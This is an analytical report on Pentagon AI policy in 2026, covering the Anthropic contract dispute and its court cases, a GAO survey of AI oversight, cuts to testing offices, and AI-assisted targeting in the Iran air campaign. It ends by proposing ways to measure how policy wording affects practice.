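Courts have since disagreed about whether the punishment was legal. Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the designation under one statute was arbitrary and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, with one of the three judges dissenting. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the majority's view that weighing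 the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties have urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what could get them designated.

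The litigation is about the penalties, so it may never settle whether "any lawful use" is a good rule. The California court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors, so it can also turn away those that refuse the clause. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open the deeper question of whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what the military may do with AI. He thinks Congress should.

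It is harder to claim that the January memo caused the dispute because the Pentagon was already demanding "all lawful uses" months before Hegseth put similar words in a strategy. The memo turned that negotiating position into a standing order for every AI contract. NSPM-11 added its termination provision after the dispute had become public. In both cases, the new wording followed what officials were already doing.

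### Is strategy language only rhetoric?

Some skeptics hold that strategies are mostly for show, so the cautions and boasts in them matter little. Research on bureaucracies partly supports this view. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal jobs program in Oakland, California, that achieved little even though nearly everyone involved supported it. They counted about 70 separate agreements that the program needed. If each independently had a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 would be about half. At 95%, it would be under 3%.

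Other studies show how leaders get staff to do what they want. Herbert Kaufman found in *The Forest Ranger* (1960) that rangers scattered across the United States largely did what their headquarters wanted. Headquarters gave them detailed manuals, inspected their work and moved them between posts often enough to limit their loyalty to any one place. In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Peter Blau described an employment office that judged staff by how many interviews they held, so they concentrated on interviews rather than on finding people jobs. When managers began to count job placements too, staff tried harder to place people, but some hid openings from their colleagues.

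These were civilian offices long before AI, and a military hierarchy may respond differently. Still, they suggest judging a strategy less by its tone than by whether it gives someone a task, requires a check on the result and ties money or careers to it. By that standard, much of Hegseth's memo is more than rhetoric. He told the CDAO to rank projects by speed and impact, and wrote that future funding would depend "principally" on measures of AI use and its effect on missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Blau's findings suggest that people will respond to whatever is easiest to count. A headquarters can raise its usage figures by having staff summarize their email with a chatbot, but showing that AI improved an operation is much harder.

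The Anthropic dispute also avoided the problem that Pressman and Wildavsky described. Hegseth did not need 70 agreements to enforce his demand, because he was dealing with one company and could cancel its contracts himself. Changing how thousands of officers weigh the risks of an AI system would take far more cooperation.

The same test distinguishes between sentences within a single paragraph of the memo. The phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism" doesn't require anyone to act. A few lines later, the order on "any lawful use" names an under secretary and gives that official a 180-day deadline.

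## Checking the words against practice

The 180-day deadline in Hegseth's memo is evidence of what he wanted, but not of what contracting staff then did. Outsiders can learn that only from evidence beyond the policy documents, such as how many weapons went through review, how many people test software and what happened when a system failed, and little of this is public.

| Sign of practice | What it could show | What is public in December 2026 |
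|---|---|---|
| Senior reviews of autonomous weapons | Whether officials apply Directive 3000.09 | A statement from 2019 that there had been none |
| Waivers | How often officials set rules aside | No count |
| Testing staff and budgets | Whether anyone can check a system before troops use it | Some figures, in memos, budget papers and audits |
| Training | Whether operators know a system's limits | Plans and orders, but few results |
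| Rules of engagement | When troops may fire and who must approve | Very little |
| Incident reports | How systems fail in use | No regular series for AI |
| Audits | What people with access found | Several reports, some with redactions |

Even a basic public list of the Pentagon's AI projects is missing. Most large federal agencies have to report their AI uses in an inventory, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, notes that the Pentagon is exempt. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors had to pick Pentagon projects from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The press sometimes reports accidents. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* mentions a Navy test in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize.

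### Weapon reviews that officials would not discuss

Practice was no easier to see when the documents used more cautious language. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. After the January 2023 update, DefenseScoop asked for months whether any weapon had gone through the review. That September, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, had given a similar answer that summer. Another official had said in August that reviews under the new edition had started but that the details were classified.

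The Pentagon may have a good reason for its silence, because confirming that a particular weapon was reviewed would tell an enemy that it can choose its own targets. Releasing only a total would reveal much less. The 2019 answer was a total, but it was zero, which is the easiest total to release. If the Pentagon announced that one weapon had passed, reporters could probably guess which.

So neither Hegseth's defenders nor critics who suspect his Pentagon of cutting corners on these reviews have an earlier figure to compare it with.

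### The GAO study of ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 14, 2026, is the best public evidence on whether staff follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill called for the study in 2024, long before Hegseth's memo.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies for intelligence, mapping and threat reduction. The projects included software that recognizes targets and AI agents that carry out tasks. GAO compared the answers with the six "tenets" for Responsible AI that a deputy secretary set out in a May 2021 memo to put the 2020 principles into effect.

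| Finding | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether there would be such monitoring | 3 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Had no project requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |

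The last row is probably the most serious. Contractors build to the requirements, so a safeguard missing from them is likely to depend on someone's goodwill later. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

In a headline, the six teams that had identified risks look worse than they should. Teams are supposed to look for risks under the guidelines, and the four that had found none may not have looked hard enough.

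Some respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that tools for applying Responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much of the sensitive work happens. The Air Force complained that vendors would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models, which makes the old "traceable" principle hard to follow.

GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, the department's main forum for sharing methods and solving problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during those months. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while it was designing its own oversight. The council still has no charter, so GAO thinks it could lapse again. The office that runs the program could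 employ ten people, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 pathway were unfinished.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email but had done neither by October 22, when GAO answered a question from NPR. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on earlier recommendations about AI staff and collaboration, which were still open in May.

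GAO did not choose the ten projects at random and warns against generalizing from them. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers were also the officials' own accounts of their projects.

A gap between the words and practice does not mean that anyone broke a rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

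### Gaps older than the memo

The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and ended almost five months before Hegseth's January 2026 speech, in which he complained about committees that take months or years. NPR describes the speech right after the survey results, so a reader could easily miss this order and conclude that his push for speed caused the gaps. Unlike the survey, the summaries of the ten projects include information up to March 2026.

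Some of the problems began before Trump took office. The council stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed while Hegseth was secretary. Officials blamed competing work, including a government-wide effort to manage AI risk. The Pentagon was also already having trouble defining its AI workforce. GAO had recommended a timeline for that work, and the department responded with a plan in August 2024 but had sent nothing further by September 2025.

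The staffing figures are harder to date. The Pentagon authorized the ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026, but those three could be all it ever filled or what was left after departures. In August 2025, before the memo, the department also moved the CDAO from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

The study therefore can't show that Hegseth's new definition of Responsible AI made practice worse, but it does show that follow-through was weak under the older, more careful language. Trump had been president for almost five months when the survey began, so the study can't isolate practice under Biden either.

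### Testing and civilian-harm offices

The clearest cuts to oversight also came before the new wording. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). The cut left fewer people to notice when a military service tests its own program too leniently, though it did not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most tests themselves.

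The testing workload has grown since then. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its testing facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of release. If each of the eight companies released a model every three months, testers would have to examine 32 models a year, each within 30 days of its release.

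Kane and Chaudhry support much of the rollback of old rules, which makes their worry about testing more persuasive. They slightly overstate their case when they say that Trump named no office in NSPM-11 to take charge of assurance, because he told the Pentagon and two intelligence leaders to develop standard testing methods. Their complaint that he directed no money to the work is fairer.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and Congress wrote the plan's main center of expertise into law. In early 2025 the Pentagon under Hegseth moved to close the center and a related policy office. Hegseth cannot abolish the center without Congress, but he can leave it with hardly any staff. He has also scorned what he calls "stupid rules of engagement". The rules are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far he has loosened them.

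Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* quotes an expert who calls a sole focus on lethality "inherently incompatible with civilian protection". The argument is plausible, but these offices were weakened months before "lethality" appeared in the AI strategy. A reader of the AI documents alone would date the change to January 2026 and miss most of it.

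### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026, 50 days after Hegseth signed his memo. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a planning tool built by Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used the two systems to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. They say this was more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion.

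By March 11 American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. The total after 38 days was about 13,000. That is roughly 460 a day for the first 12 days and 290 a day after that.

A listed target may not have been struck, and one target may take several strikes, so counts of targets and strikes can differ. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives 13,000 as the number of airstrikes but also quotes an official who uses the same figure for targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which leaves about 8,000 of the 13,000 unexplained.

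It is also unclear how much of the work AI did. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven supported strikes "across the entire battle space", but didn't say how many targets the software had found. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarized intelligence reports, a more modest job than generating targets. Tech Brew says about 20 people "apparently" did the target identification that had taken 2,000 analysts in 2003.

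How much Maven's use grew depends on the measure. Month on month, use rose 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones, while peak daily use measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose 4,425%. The same staff could have produced all three increases by giving the software much longer documents.

#### What is known about human checks

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the AI systems his command was using. In April he said humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. The known details of the software are consistent with these statements. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a user choosing an aircraft or other asset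 for a mission, ordering the strike and watching the result.

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI is "supporting the kill chain" or "controlling" it. Public evidence suggests that AI played a supporting role in Iran. But a person can make the final decision and still approve nearly everything the software suggests. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Kane and Chaudhry think language models make it worse because their recommendations are articulate and precise.

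Outsiders can't judge whether the human checks were real without knowing how many officers reviewed targets, how long they spent on each one, what they could see besides the software's output and how often they rejected a target, and none of this is public. If the 20 people Tech Brew mentions worked in two shifts and shared 1,000 targets equally, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. But those people may have identified targets rather than approved them, and planners had probably studied many of the fixed sites for years.

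On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Breaking Defense reports that the cause was apparently outdated intelligence, and notes that such errors happened before AI. There is no public evidence that software picked the school. The case still shows a weakness in relying on human approval, because an officer who checks a target against the same outdated file will make the same mistake, even with more time.

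#### Why the campaign can't be traced to a document

Several conflicting written policies could have influenced how officers used AI in Iran. Hegseth had pressed for speed in a memo that was in force. The Biden framework of 2024, including its rule on estimating civilian casualties, was also formally in force. Trump did not rescind it until June, so the bombing cannot be a result of NSPM-11. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, not software that recommends targets. Anthropic's usage policy required humans to make targeting decisions, according to CBS, but on the afternoon before the war began, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. Central Command used Claude the next day, which suggests that even a direct presidential order takes time to change practice.

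The memo also did not create Maven, which dates from 2017. It may have made officers more willing to trust the tool, or a commander facing thousands of Iranian targets might have used it just as heavily under any strategy.

An earlier case has the same problem. In February 2024, under Biden, American strikes in Iraq and Syria killed a man named Abdul-Rahman. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* describes him as the first known civilian killed in a series of strikes that the military had acknowledged carrying out with AI. Asked about AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. The "traceable" principle, which promises auditable methods, had been official policy for four years at the time of the strikes.

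#### The September hearing

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

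That is a sound warning about how such systems can fail, but it doesn't measure how often officers in the Iran campaign deferred to software, and only the Pentagon has the records needed to measure that.

### Missed demonstrations

Practice can also be slower than bold language about speed suggests. Hegseth's department set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They had hoped the demonstrations would show small teams improving the technology quickly in near-operational conditions.

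Adoption figures have a similar gap. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, found that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI. The increase in the title means use is almost 19 times what it was. If that figure counts users, fewer than 3% of employees were using AI at the start, so the large percentage mostly reflects a low starting point.

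Priorities that senior officials announce may not reach individual projects. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports a GAO warning that Under Secretary Emil Michael has little assurance that research the services pay for themselves matches his priorities. Officials can call for speed 24 times in a memo and still miss their own deadline, so a count of "accelerate" is a poor measure of how fast the Pentagon is moving. The same caution applies to counting "responsible" in the older documents.

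### A design that could link words to conduct

A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of new wording, because too much else changed at the same time, including a war, a reorganization and the AI models themselves. A better design compares activities that the new wording affects with similar ones that it doesn't. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

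A is the average for the affected group, and C is the average for the comparison group. The number 1 means before the change, and 2 means after.

Hegseth's memo allows an unusually good comparison because his Barrier Removal Board cannot waive tests required by statute. Suppose that tests required only by Pentagon rules fell from 120 days per program to 70, while tests required by statute fell from 100 days to 90. The ten-day fall is an estimate of the effect of everything else that was speeding programs up, so subtracting it from the 50-day fall gives an estimated effect of 40 fewer days of testing per program.

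Other dated changes could work in a similar way.

| Change in wording | Affected group | Comparison group | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 memo | Tests that the board can waive | Tests required by statute | Days of testing; failures found after fielding |
| End of the 2024 framework, June 2026 | High-impact AI in national security agencies | High-impact AI in civilian agencies | Share with an independent evaluation |
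| Next edition of Directive 3000.09 | Weapons whose review rules change | Weapons whose rules stay the same | Reviews begun, passed and refused |
| Fiscal 2027 defense act, if the Senate's wording survives | Software for planning attacks | Software for planning supplies | Errors that human reviewers catch |

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the change. Researchers can check this against several earlier years, and if the groups were already diverging, the estimate is unreliable. They also need to choose the date carefully, because the Pentagon was demanding "all lawful uses" from Anthropic months before the memo. A study of contract terms that began in January 2026 would miss the start of the change. The Senate bill poses a different problem because it could tighten the rules and increase the number of systems at once. Liang notes that the committee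 also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

Researchers should choose the indicators before they see any results, and pair each measure of speed with a measure of harm. Forty fewer days of testing might mean that testers skipped something important or that they stopped repeating work. Counting the faults that troops find later would help researchers tell which.

Human review needs its own indicator. If officers reject only one suggested target in a thousand, the software may be excellent or the officers may be approving its suggestions with little scrutiny. An exercise could test this by inserting deliberately wrong suggestions, such as a hospital labeled as a barracks, and counting how many the officers catch. Running the exercise under both the old and new guidance, with the same software and time limits, would allow a fair comparison of the two.

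GAO's 2025 survey could serve as a baseline for the memo. GAO could ask the same ten projects the same questions again, but it would need many more projects to detect anything short of a dramatic change. If six of ten projects met a standard in one survey and three of a different ten met it in the next, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. With 100 projects in each survey, chance alone would very rarely produce a fall from 60 to 30.

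Outsiders could not carry out most of this design because the records are secret. GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general could, and they could publish totals without naming any weapon. If a total is so small that it might identify a weapon, they could report it as "fewer than five," which would still disclose more than the Pentagon has about its weapon reviews since 2019.
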